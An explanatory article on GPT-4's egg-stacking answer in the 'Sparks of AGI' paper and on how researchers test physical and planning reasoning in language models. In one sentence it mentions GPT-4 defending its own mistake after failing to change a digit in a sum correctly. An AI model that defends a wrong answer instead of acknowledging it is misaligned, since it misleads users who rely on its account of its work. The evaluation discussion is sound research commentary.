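# The "Sparks of AGI" object-stacking puzzle and the debate over world models in language models

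## The puzzle, GPT-4's answer and how it became famous

The stacking puzzle is to arrange a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. Microsoft researchers gave it to GPT-4, a language model built by OpenAI, in late 2022, some months before the public could use the model. GPT-4 gave a neat answer, layer by layer. The exchange appeared in March 2023 in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (the Sparks paper), by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and 12 colleagues. Journalists reported it, and it became a common example of a machine that seemed to understand the physical world. It also added to a longer dispute over whether language models contain world models, meaning internal representations of how some part of the world works, or rely on something simpler.

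A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with a huge number of adjustable values, that learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text. As This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth* explained it, the program receives a line of text with the last word missing and guesses the word, and the training procedure then adjusts the values according to whether the guess was right. To produce an answer, the finished model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Communications of the ACM's *What Would the Chatbot Say?* gives the example that "phone" or "plug" is a better guess than "happy" after "ear". Nobody ever gives the model a list of objects with their shapes and weights, or a rule for putting big things under small ones.

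Physical common sense is knowledge of what rolls, breaks, balances or bears weight, and there were decent reasons to expect a next-word predictor to be bad at it. *PIQA* (2019), a test of this knowledge in language models, starts from the observation that children form concepts from the physical properties of objects before they learn to speak. One of its questions is how to separate egg whites from the yolk using a water bottle, and the two candidate answers differ in whether you squeeze the bottle before pressing it to the yolk. xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* (2023), a blog post from the month of GPT-4's release, argues that the most basic facts about tools and common objects often go unsaid online. In its example, GPT-4 is asked about eating soup with a fork and gives tips on tilting the bowl and scooping.

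### Two answers to one question

The researchers listed "a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail" and asked GPT-4 how to stack them "onto each other in a stable manner". Fox Business printed parts of the reply in *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*, and Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's first author, read its opening aloud on This American Life.

GPT-4 described building the stack from the bottom up. The book goes flat on a table or the floor, where it makes a broad, sturdy base. The nine eggs go on the book in a 3-by-3 square, with some space between them, to spread the weight evenly. The laptop lies on the eggs, and the bottle, empty and closed, stands on the laptop. The nail goes on the bottle cap last, flat end down and point up. GPT-4 also said to check the eggs for cracks, and not to shake or tilt the bottle or touch the nail once it is in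 place.

David Kestenbaum, who reported the radio story, singled out the eggs. Nine round and fragile things become one level layer, and nothing in the prompt had suggested a grid. The reasons GPT-4 attached to its steps are more uneven than the steps themselves. It wrote that the nail's "sharp tip will prevent it from rolling or sliding off the bottle", which is odd, since a tip that points at the ceiling holds nothing in place. If anything keeps the nail there, it is the flat head. (Whether the whole pile would stand is a separate matter, and none of these accounts describes anyone building it.)

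GPT-4's answer was impressive partly because the researchers had given the same question to the older ChatGPT, whose reply Bubeck read out first. ChatGPT put the bottle on a flat surface, balanced the nail on top of the bottle, and then placed the eggs on top of the nail. Kestenbaum remarked that the system seemed to know nothing and was only continuing the sentence. Bubeck agreed, but called GPT-4 "a different beast". GPT-4 also produces text by continuing it one word at a time, so Kestenbaum's description of the process fits both systems. They differed in how sensible their answers were.

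The researchers made up the question because they had no other way to be sure it was not in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI had not published what text the model was trained on, and it may have included most of the internet. If the training data contains a test question or a close relative of one, a problem known as contamination, a right answer may come from memory. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck gave the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of test questions from Google. Its makers had hidden a code in the files so that anyone could tell whether a model had been trained on them. GPT-4 had learned the code, and Bubeck concluded that the whole collection was useless for testing it. He wanted "creative questions, difficult questions" that a search would not turn up, and the puzzle about stacking eggs, a laptop and a nail seemed to be one. "And this is not online,"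 he told Kestenbaum. The team ran follow-up experiments to rule out copying in another of their tests, a drawing, but he offered no comparable check for the egg puzzle.

### What the researchers concluded

Four of the authors talked at length about their months with GPT-4, and all four described starting out doubtful.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, first saw GPT-4 when Greg Brockman of OpenAI demonstrated it. Lee was uneasy at the time about how much money Microsoft was putting into this kind of technology. GPT-4 picked the right answers to problems from a school biology exam, which did not surprise him much, but then it explained them, using the word "because" and laying out causes and effects in the right order. In an interview that Microsoft Research (2023) released the same month as the paper, Lee recalled telling his colleague Eric Horvitz that this should be impossible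 for a mere language model. Horvitz did not know where the analysis was coming from either.

The test that Lee lost sleep over was about minds. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-4 correctly answered that John would still think the cat was in the basket and Mark would think it was in the box, adding that the box and the basket think nothing. Questions of this type are well known, so this one lacked the stacking puzzle's main merit, novelty. Lee told Kestenbaum that he was still unwilling to say that GPT-4 truly understands. He also explained why others would be tempted to say so, telling Microsoft's interviewer that people cannot help treating these systems as if they had feelings, just as they cannot talk themselves out of an optical illusion.

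Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, had the sharpest version of the sceptical view, which he illustrated with a story about his wife, a psychologist. When a mathematics professor they met in Tel Aviv described his research, she told him he was basically looking at the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up from Eldan. She happened to be exactly right, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan thought language models were doing the same thing, and keeping it up a little longer each year. He changed his mind after many long conversations with GPT-4 about advanced mathematics, in which he kept expecting to find that it was bluffing and did not. He called the system "an intellectual being" by his own standards, then partly retracted this, saying that perhaps he did not want to call it intelligent, only able to do what an intelligent person can do.

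Bubeck's turning point came when he asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams, and it produced a crude but recognisable one. "It really understood something," he said of that moment on the podcast. His explanation starts from networks that classify photographs, which develop edge detectors without being told to because edges are part of the structure of images. He suggested that GPT-4's training text was so large and varied that intelligence was the only structure connecting all of it, so the network had to become intelligent to predict it. He called this "kind of a crazy sentence" but a reasonable hypothesis that might take decades to settle.

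He was just as direct about what GPT-4 lacked, saying it could not plan ahead. When asked to change one digit of a sum to alter the result in a given way, it named a digit more or less at random instead of trying the options, and then defended its mistake. It also kept no memory from one session to the next and could not easily learn a new concept. When the interviewer asked how much a system can learn about things like gravity from language alone, Bubeck, who called GPT-4's egg answer "absolutely the right answer", said the current set-up had a fundamental limitation. He thought the next step would be to connect such a system to a simulator in which it could run experiments, as babies do when they play with a ball.

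Ece Kamar at first assumed that the unicorn came from the internet. She changed her mind after colleagues deleted its horn from the code and turned the animal around, and a fresh session of GPT-4 put the horn back on the head. On a later episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, she rejected the view that the model only repeated patterns from its training text, because it could combine information into something new. She added that not all of its insights were correct and that it was "not a planner yet". She also thought there were "really big questions" about how to evaluate such models, since the old method of holding back part of the data for testing no longer applied.

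The stacking puzzle figures surprisingly little in these accounts. Lee credits the biology exam and the cat, Eldan the mathematics, and Bubeck the unicorn. The puzzle does not come up in the three Microsoft podcasts. Inside the company, it seems to have been one good answer among a great many, and the paper's judgment rested on all of them together. *Sparks of AGI* said that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. The paper's own definition, which Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* reproduced, included reasoning, planning and the ability to learn from experience. By Bubeck's account, GPT-4 was weak at planning and could barely learn from experience, so "incomplete" was a substantial qualification.

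### From "a plausible plan" to "understanding"

Early coverage focused on the paper's larger claim about artificial general intelligence. BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), published on 30 March, reported that the team had worked for six months with an unrestricted version of the model while helping to build it into Microsoft's Bing search engine. Objections followed quickly. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), the computer scientist Talia Ringer granted that the paper had "some interesting phenomena" but called its claims "really over-the-top".

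The puzzle became famous on 16 May, when Cade Metz opened a New York Times story about the paper with it. Other outlets retold the story within days. Fox Business repeated Lee's remark to the Times that his scepticism had turned into frustration, annoyance and "maybe even fear". It also reported that the researchers, unsure how to describe what they had seen, chose the title "Sparks of A.G.I." because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination. They had tested an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI fine-tuned it for the public, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful, Fox Business added. Outsiders could therefore try the puzzle on the public GPT-4, but not on the version the researchers had tested.

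These accounts make claims of very different strength about the same answer. Axios, which called the Times story "provocative", was the most careful, writing that GPT-4 "provided a plausible plan" when asked about the five objects. Readers can check that judgment by reading the answer. Fox Business introduced the exchange as a puzzle "that should have required an understanding of the physical world". The phrase describes the puzzle, and "should have" leaves open whether GPT-4 solved it some other way. But a reader who accepts that the puzzle requires understanding, and then sees it solved, will conclude that GPT-4 understood. The same article later quotes Bubeck's "it really understood something", which he had said about the unicorn. HotHardware went further in its headline, *Microsoft Researchers Claim ChatGPT AI Is Showing Signs Of Human Reasoning*, and wrote in the text that the example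 "allegedly shows a spark of true logical deduction".

This American Life went furthest in attributing understanding to GPT-4. After Bubeck reads the answer, the reporter, Kestenbaum, marvels at "all the things it seemed to be understanding here", such as that eggs are roundish and fragile and that a book is flat. A few sentences later he goes further: "Maybe it was actually understanding what the objects were and reasoning". Bubeck himself says at this point only that the answer is right and is not online. Near the end of the segment, Kestenbaum sets out the hypothesis that Bubeck had floated in March, this time without the "maybe". "To get the next word right, it had to truly understand" the words before it, he says, and so the network had to build up some understanding of what an egg is.

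Kestenbaum did hedge. He introduced that passage as "a theory anyway" and told listeners more than once that people might be fooling themselves. He also listed some of GPT-4's failures. It got basic arithmetic and tic-tac-toe wrong, and it confidently placed a McDonald's at the wrong gate of Seattle's airport. One veteran AI researcher told him that next-word prediction would improve only up to a point. Several others who had read the Sparks paper objected that proving something is intelligent would take all kinds of experiments that nobody had run yet.

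## What one impressive answer can and cannot show

The stacking exchange is like a medical case report, in which a doctor describes something remarkable seen in one patient. Other doctors learn from the report that the thing can happen, but not how often or why. The exchange consists of one question, one answer from GPT-4, and one from the older ChatGPT for comparison. Its value as a case report still depends on GPT-4's answer being correct.

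### Would the stack stand?

Crushing the eggs is the least of the stack's problems. Suppose the laptop weighs 1.5 kg and the bottle 0.8 kg, which is heavy for the empty bottle GPT-4 specified. Together they press down with about 22.6 newtons (a newton is roughly the weight of a small apple). If nine eggs shared this equally, each would carry about 2.5 newtons. But eggs differ in size and their shells hardly give, so a stiff, flat object will rest on about three of them. A better estimate is 7.5 newtons on each of the three tallest eggs.

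Álvarez, Almendro-Vedia and Herranz (2026), in *Quality and Processing Behavior of Egg White and Yolk*, laid supermarket eggs on their sides, 20 from free-range hens and 20 from barn hens, and pressed a flat probe onto each until the shell broke. This took about 48 newtons on average for both kinds. *Sea urchin waste as valuable alternative source of calcium* gives lower averages, between about 32 and 37 newtons, for eggs pressed around the middle, where the shell is weakest. The load on each of the three tallest eggs is less than a quarter of the lowest of these averages. A single egg could probably support the whole load of 22.6 newtons.

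Balance is harder. *ShapeStacks* (2018), a study of how computer-vision systems judge towers of objects, gives the standard condition that an object on top of another is stable if and only if its centre of mass lies above the area of contact. For a taller stack, you apply this condition at each level, working down from the top and treating everything above that level as one rigid body. With the laptop on three eggs, the relevant area is the triangle between the three points where it touches them. A bottle in the middle of the laptop is fine, but one 15 cm off centre would shift the combined centre of mass by about 5 cm, roughly as far out as the outer row of eggs, leaving the laptop on the verge of tipping.

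In GPT-4's answer, as quoted in the New York Times story that Khaleej Times reprinted, the laptop will "fit snugly within the boundaries of the book and the eggs". This is usually false, because most laptops are wider than most books. The error does little harm, because an equal overhang on both sides leaves the centre of mass where it was. The same passage describes the laptop as lying "with the screen facing down and the keyboard facing up". This is true of any closed laptop the right way up, though it sounds confused at first.

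The main weakness of GPT-4's answer is that eggs roll, and the space it leaves between them gives each egg room to move. An egg on its side turns freely about its long axis, but tipping it onto its end requires lifting whatever rests on it. Nine parallel eggs would therefore act as rollers under the laptop, while eggs pointing in different directions would hold it fairly still. The quoted parts of the answer contain no instruction about which way the eggs should point.

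Unequal heights make this worse by tilting the laptop. The supermarket eggs Álvarez and colleagues bought came from weight classes that run from 53 to 73 g. A 73 g egg is about a tenth wider than a 53 g egg of the same shape, a difference of nearly 5 mm. Over 10 cm, that makes a slope of nearly three degrees. The nail can just about stand on that slope, since one 7.5 cm long with a flat 8 mm head falls over at about six degrees.

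A patient person could probably build the stack on a level table, but slamming a door could probably topple it. This judgment is based on arithmetic, and nobody seems to have published a trial with real eggs.

Axios called GPT-4's answer "a plausible plan", which is a fair description. Bubeck's "absolutely the right answer" is harder to defend, because nobody had specified what counted as right, including how long the pile had to stand or whether the eggs could stay in their carton. Jiangren, a Chinese-language course page that teaches the puzzle as an exercise, suggests adding a rule such as "Do not place fragile items under heavy items", which would make GPT-4's answer wrong.

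For comparison, *ESI-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, has an explicit rule for judging stacks. It simulates the possible stacking orders of two or three objects and lets each pile settle for 60 steps. An object counts as resting on another if its lowest point is at least 2 cm above the other's and the two overlap by at least a tenth when seen from above. It counts as upright if it leans by less than about 26 degrees. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and would not suit the puzzle as it stands. A nail on a bottle covers about 1% of the bottle's footprint, so it would fail the overlap test even if it were steady. *ESI-Bench* avoids this problem by first scaling its objects to the same width. But two people who apply the rule will reach the same verdict, and neither can change the rule after seeing an answer they like.

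### One run of one question

Even if the answer was right, the same question could get a bad answer the next time, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Ece Kamar, who co-wrote the Sparks paper, told the Times, "These behaviors are not always consistent."

One success in one try gives very little information about a model's success rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only rates below 5%, because a model with a 5% rate would still have a one in twenty chance of solving the puzzle. Twenty successes in twenty tries would rule out rates below 86%, since a model with an 86% rate has only about a one in twenty chance of succeeding every time. One try each is also too few to show that GPT-4 is better than ChatGPT at the puzzle. If both solved it half the time, GPT-4 would succeed and ChatGPT would fail in a quarter of such comparisons.

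This calculation, however, treats the answer as a pass or a fail, like a coin toss, when it was much richer than that. Five objects can be stacked in 120 different orders, most of them unworkable, and nobody had suggested putting the eggs in a 3-by-3 grid. A process with no information about the shapes of eggs and books would almost never produce such an arrangement by luck. One good answer is therefore enough to show that GPT-4 could, at least sometimes, combine relevant facts about these objects, but not how often it could do so or by what means.

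Luck could still explain an impressive answer if the researchers tried many questions and printed the best results. A model that did well on one prompt in ten would produce ten good examples in a hundred attempts, and the Microsoft team had months with GPT-4 and published a 155-page paper. They also reported failures, including the sum in which GPT-4 could not find the right digit to change. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes another failure, in which Bubeck's team asked for a poem whose last line was its first line backwards. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and so had to finish with the ungrammatical "Crowd the across voice his heard I."

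These failures are decent evidence that the team was not hiding GPT-4's weaknesses, but we still don't know how many questions of this sort the team tried in total.

Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Times that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches", and pointed out that "Sparks of AGI" calls its own approach subjective and informal in its introduction. The informality was partly justified, because at least one large collection of standard questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data, and loose exploration is a respectable way to find out what deserves a proper test. But such exploration can only support a modest conclusion, such as that a result deserves further study, and the claim that GPT-4 is an early version of artificial general intelligence goes much further.

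### What outsiders could not check

The day after the paper appeared, Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of language models, complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about GPT-4's design or training data, so the paper's central claim "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny". He compared the researchers to a crank who demands scientific credit for an idea and shows its output but refuses to explain how it works.

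Bubeck's team invented the egg question so that they would not need to see GPT-4's training data. This guards well against GPT-4 having memorised the exact question and its answer, but less well against it having seen similar material. Piling books on eggshells is a familiar classroom demonstration of how strong shells are, and advice to put wide, flat things at the bottom is common. GPT-4 would still have had to combine these pieces, which is not trivial but is a smaller achievement than working out from scratch that eggs can hold up a laptop.

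A model can also get a new question right by using a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often works without representing why the answer is right. Ananya gives an example in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, taken from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A tree crashes through a roof, and "it" needs repairing. Ordinary text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so a model can choose the roof from word statistics alone. When Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered such sentences until they were nonsense, the model RoBERTa still got at least 60% of them "right", where guessing would give 50%.

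Ananya also describes work by Nouha Dziri's team, who checked each step when language models multiplied numbers. The models got some products right even though their intermediate steps were completely wrong. GPT-4's answer about the nail is a bit like this, because it put the nail in a sensible place but explained the choice badly.

Marcus also relayed a concern from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who had told him that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to its training text. If so, a question might be new to the model only the first time someone asked it. Testers can avoid this problem by writing new questions for every test, but that takes more work and makes comparisons between models less exact.

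Outsiders could also test only the public GPT-4, which was weaker than the version in the paper, so the original claim was hard to check. If the public model failed the puzzle, its fine-tuning might be the cause, and if it succeeded, that was only indirect evidence about the paper's version. This objection matters somewhat less now, because few people still care what one unreleased model could do in 2022, and anyone can give its successors a new stacking puzzle.

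Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Times that people anthropomorphise complicated machines and that "everybody does that", including those who work in the field. She thought it unclear whether anything like human reasoning or common sense lay behind GPT-4's text. If she is right about people, the astonishment of Microsoft's experts adds little evidence that GPT-4 understands, because they might have been astonished even if it did not. They could still be right, since a bias towards seeing minds explains why someone would believe GPT-4 understands but does not show that the belief is false. Researchers can guard against this bias by having people mark answers without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them, or by fixing a scoring rule in advance.

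### Asking again

Outsiders soon tried the puzzle and variants of it on the public GPT-4. The most telling attempt came from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote her own version. According to an article preserved in The Mail Archive, a store of mailing-list messages, she asked GPT-4 to stack a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow. It proposed standing the toothpick in the pudding, putting the marshmallow on the toothpick, and balancing the full glass on the marshmallow. Because the objects were new, remembering the published answer could not help, and GPT-4's grasp of the general rule that wide, sturdy things go at the bottom was apparently too weak to prevent the mistake.

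*GPT-4 & Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Hypotenuse AI, a company that sells AI tools to online shops, also reports a rerun of the original question. GPT-4 starts with the book, puts the laptop on it and lays the bottle on its side on the laptop. The nail lies across the bottle, and the eggs go on top of the nail in a carton that was not on the list. Putting the laptop under the eggs is arguably an improvement, but balancing a carton on a nail on a round bottle is not. The company was checking a report that GPT-4 had got worse over time, but one run cannot show whether it had. Even if the same model had produced both this answer and the famous one, one success in two tries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate from about 1% to about 99%.

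twitskeptic, a user of the social network Mastodon, altered a different example from the paper. In the old river-crossing riddle, a man has to ferry a fox, a chicken and some corn across one at a time, without leaving the fox alone with the chicken or the chicken alone with the corn. He takes the chicken first, since foxes don't eat corn. GPT-4 solved this, and when twitskeptic asked how, it replied that it already knew the puzzle. That reply is weak evidence, because GPT-4 generates explanations of itself in the same way as any other text. The altered version is better evidence. With a cow in place of the fox, GPT-4 left the cow alone with the corn, as you would expect if it was following the familiar solution without checking who eats what. This does not transfer neatly to the eggs, which had no familiar solution to follow.

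The puzzle has since appeared in several other publications. By July 2023, TechHQ's *Intelligence test* (2023) had used it to compare GPT-4 with other chatbots. Prompt Engineering Guide's *Physical Reasoning with LLMs* reprints it word for word as a standard test, with code for sending it to GPT-4, and the German edition, *Physisches Reasoning mit LLMs*, translates it. Jiangren also lists properties for the reader to consider (weight, fragility, shape, base area) and provides a checklist for marking the result. News sites printed GPT-4's answer.

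The training data of any model trained on web text from after March 2023 may include the puzzle and its published answer. Such a model could answer correctly from memory, so a correct answer is no longer evidence of reasoning, though a wrong one would still be informative.

### The sceptics' examples

Sceptics need to be just as careful. One failure in one try rules out only success rates above 95%, and sceptics can choose their examples as freely as Microsoft's researchers could. They also tend to grade answers by personal judgement. xcorr gave GPT-4's advice on eating soup with a fork two out of four, judging two of the suggestions absurd, but a reader replied that they were not ridiculous at all.

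After its anecdotes, the same blog post reports a larger test. The author gave GPT-4 1,000 sets of three everyday objects, asked for the odd one out in each, and compared its choices with those of a large group of people. GPT-4 agreed with them 63% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and the practical ceiling was about 92% because people disagree among themselves. The older GPT-3.5 reached 55%, and only with a majority vote over three attempts. These results don't support the claim that GPT-4 has no common sense or the claim that it thinks as people do, and no single item could have revealed them.

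People still cite single failures of language models. For example, Princeton AI's 2026 paper *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 trying to stack three blocks in a stable T shape. The model stuck with a naive arrangement that could not stand, although turning one block by 45 degrees would have given the others enough support. This illustrates well how trial and error might help, but like the egg puzzle, it is a single example and therefore weak evidence of what language models can do in general.

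Marcus's examples have the longest history. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a company shows off a new AI, Marcus or someone like him finds trivial tasks that it fails, and a bigger model then solves them. The critics then find slightly less trivial tasks, and the cycle repeats. Much of this has happened. In January 2020 Marcus published easy problems that GPT-2 failed, and within about two years GPT-3 could solve most of them. He wrote 15 new ones for GPT-3, and GPT-4 solved most of those. Later he found mistakes in tables made by the free version of ChatGPT, but o1, a paid model already on sale, did the same tasks without those mistakes.

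In December 2024, Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that his critics confuse a specific example with a class of errors. He and Davis had argued in 2020 that GPT-3 had trouble with causality and physical reasoning, among other things. Marcus wrote that newer models could handle the examples they had published, but those were presumably in the training data by then, and none of the underlying weaknesses was "remotely robustly solved".

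He has a point, and the same point disqualifies the egg puzzle as a test today. But the argument becomes too convenient if every example a new model solves counts as memorised and every new failure counts as proof that the whole class of errors remains. If models had improved only on the published examples, new failures should have stayed as easy to find as in 2020, but according to Astral Codex Ten, critics had to look a little harder each time.

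Retesting old failures under fixed conditions helps somewhat. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), a report from New York University, did this for pictures that earlier systems had got wrong. ChatGPT had three attempts at each picture and was told what was wrong after every miss. In November 2024 it failed on 11 examples, and by July 2025 it had improved very substantially. Marcus could still object that the prompts were old. To settle the matter for physical reasoning, someone has to define the class of problems in advance and then draw new ones from it that no model has seen.

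## Controlled tests of stacking and physical common sense

Researchers in automated planning have had a suitable class of stacking problems, called Blocksworld, for decades. Coloured blocks stand on a table, some on top of others, and the task is to rearrange them into a given order, one block at a time. A block can be lifted only if it is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it, and it can be placed only on the table or on another clear block. A computer can generate any number of these problems and check every answer, so no person has to judge whether a plan looks sensible.

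Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and you want a tower with blue on top, yellow in the middle and red at the bottom. You can build it by putting red on the table, then yellow on red, then blue on yellow. Each move is a lift and a placement, so the plan has six steps. If you get blue onto yellow first, you have to take it off again before you can move yellow onto red. If you put yellow on red first, the blue block is stuck under both of them.

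Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 problems of this kind, each with three to five blocks, and explained the rules in plain English. GPT-4 solved 210 (35%) without a worked example and 206 with one. The team also showed 50 people a worked example and gave each of them one problem from the same set, which 39 of them solved.

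The team then renamed the actions and conditions without changing the rules. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the condition that the hand is empty became "harmony". The new problems would be just as easy as the old ones for an ordinary planning program, but GPT-4 solved only one of the 600, and none when the names were random strings. When a checking program pointed out the errors in 50 failed plans with ordinary names, GPT-4 corrected 41 of them within 15 rounds, but with the misleading names it corrected only five of 50.

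Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was matching patterns, since a change of names shouldn't affect reasoning. That doesn't quite follow, because people might also do much worse if they had to "feast" one object from another, and the 50 volunteers were given only the ordinary version. But the result does show that GPT-4's 35% score depended on the usual meanings of words like "stack", and not just on the rules in the prompt, and the egg puzzle contains many such words.

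### What reasoning models changed

Scores rose sharply with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) gave the same 600 problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) generated 45 new and far larger problems, which also reduced the risk of contamination.

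| Model | Problems | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600, with 3–5 blocks | 35% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | same 600 | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | same 600 | 98% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 45, with up to 477 blocks | 47% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | same 45 | 76% | 69% |

The disguised names are misleading words in the first three rows and random strings in the last two. GPT-5 scored lower than o1-preview but was not necessarily worse, since o1-preview solved only 24% of a harder set with six to 20 blocks. o1-preview also struggled to identify problems with no solution, writing out full plans for 54 of 100 such problems.

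Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the 45 large problems, while the best of three specialised planning programs solved 29, although those programs typically need only seconds on a single processor. Disguising problems with random names has also become less effective. Gemini's written working showed that it regularly recognised Blocksworld from the structure of the rules alone, so it could draw on whatever it had learned about such problems in training. But Corrêa and colleagues also tested four other kinds of planning problem that Gemini never recognised in disguise. It solved 134 of these tasks with random names and 141 with ordinary ones, so memory of a familiar puzzle cannot explain much of its success on them.

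These seem to be the newest published Blocksworld scores, and they predate the models of autumn 2026. They show that the collapse of 2023 was specific to GPT-4 and its contemporaries, not a permanent limit on language models. But Blocksworld has no physics. Its blocks have no weight and never slip, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model can work out how to stack objects like eggs.

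### The same problem with different numbers

Blocksworld problems differ in difficulty, so some variation in results is natural. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) held the difficulty fixed in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. Their "Alice in Wonderland" problem does not involve physics. Alice has, for example, three brothers and six sisters, and the task is to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. In general, it is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, regardless of how many brothers she has.

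The team wrote four versions that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven, and tested GPT-4 on each version 60 times. GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another. The team found the same pattern whether they encouraged GPT-4 to think carefully or told it to answer with only a number.

To check whether GPT-4 had trouble with family relationships or with adding one, the team kept the sentence about Alice and changed the question. They asked how many siblings she has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question requires the same sum as the original problem. Models answered all three reliably, whatever the numbers, so they could interpret the sentence, do the arithmetic and account for Alice being a girl, but they could not reliably combine these steps when the question was about her brother.

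Asking one question many times is therefore not enough. Someone who asked only the easy version 60 times could have reported that GPT-4 had mastered the problem, while someone who asked only the hard version could have reported that GPT-4 was hopeless, and both would have had consistent results. A comparable check on the egg puzzle would use four or 16 eggs instead of nine, and a tray instead of the laptop.

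The reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did better on average, but their scores still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. Newer models' training data may include the problem, which can raise scores a lot. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of it, the model's results went from zero to strong on every version.

### Stories about things that break

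In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues tested common sense about objects that break, roll and fall, along with everyday reasoning about other people. Experts wrote 24 story templates without help from a language model, and a program filled in names, objects and other details to produce 5,760 items. Each item has a short story, a question and four possible answers.

In one story, someone either puts a glass ornament down gently or drops it. Everything else is the same in both versions, including the possible answers, so a model that always predicts that glass breaks will be wrong half the time. Other versions add a helpful hint or an irrelevant thought about buying a saucepan. Harder stories require two conclusions, such as whether the object broke and whether its owner will be upset.

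The team tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini) and 147 people. On the simpler stories, people got roughly 86% right. GPT-4o scored about three points lower overall, a small but probably real difference. The other three models trailed people by around 10 points, and GPT-4o-mini trailed by about 20 on the questions that required inference. Relative to people, every model did worse on stories that depended on what an object can be used for, losing a further 10 to 25 points, and better on stories about feelings. On the harder stories, people's scores dropped considerably, and GPT-4o matched them. The researchers suspect that the format put people at a disadvantage here, because the right answer could depend on a phrase that a casual reader would miss.

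As a check, the models also answered background questions, such as which objects in a story were fragile. GPT-4o got only 59% of these right, although it scored 96% on basic comprehension. This is hard to reconcile with how well it predicted what would break. It may have used some other cue in the stories, or the background questions may have been flawed. Human scores on those questions would help settle this, but Prunty and colleagues didn't collect them because they assumed adults would find the questions too easy.

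INTUIT is the closest of these tests to the egg puzzle in subject. Its results show fairly clearly that models from 2024 and early 2025 had a lot of physical common sense, though somewhat less than people, and were particularly weak on the uses of objects. All four models tested are now out of date.

### Blocks that can fall over

INTUIT grades answers against its writers' judgment, while *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a physics simulator. This is the Princeton test in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed to build a T out of three blocks. The model directs a simulated robot arm and succeeds only if every cube ends up at its target position and stays there.

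The team tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 23 easy structures, which require only picking up cubes and putting them in the right place, and 27 hard ones. In the more generous of two set-ups, a model had three attempts at each structure and could keep notes between attempts. With these notes, the models built over 90% of the easy structures on average. Gemini did best on the hard structures, building two of the 27, and nearly all the other scores were zero. The team ran each test only once because of the cost, so small differences between the models mean little, but the gap between easy and hard structures is far too large to be due to chance.

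The T has one cube at the bottom and two side by side on top. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so half of each upper cube overhangs the lower one. Each upper cube's centre of mass is exactly above the lower cube's edge, so the slightest nudge will tip it off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees puts its diagonal, about 5.7 cm long, beneath the upper cubes. Its corners then reach more than 8 mm past the centres of the upper cubes, so both sit safely.

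Claude Opus 4.6 got surprisingly close. According to its notes, which Princeton AI published, it worked out the half overlap and correctly called it "inherently marginal". But it suspected that the gripper had knocked the cube off, and it wrongly supposed that the two upper cubes would steady each other once both were in place. The cubes can push against each other but not pull, so each falls outwards. By the third attempt it was holding one of the upper cubes in the gripper and had concluded that two cubes out of three was the maximum. In its closing note it mentioned "wedging, angling" as a possible creative solution, "but unlikely". It could have tried angling a cube at any time, because every command to place a cube had an angle setting.

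Claude Opus 4.6 could identify why the obvious arrangement, a T, was unstable, but it failed because it kept returning to that arrangement instead of looking for another. Princeton AI identifies the same pattern in most of the failures it examined, and Ghugare and colleagues note that many people also picture the unstable T first. Some of the hard tasks are closer to riddles than to physics problems. In one, two cubes have to hang in mid-air, one above the other. The solution is to stack them and hold the pair up with the gripper, but Claude Opus 4.6 planned a test for an invisible platform. A low score on such tasks therefore reflects a lack of inventiveness as well as any gaps in physical understanding.

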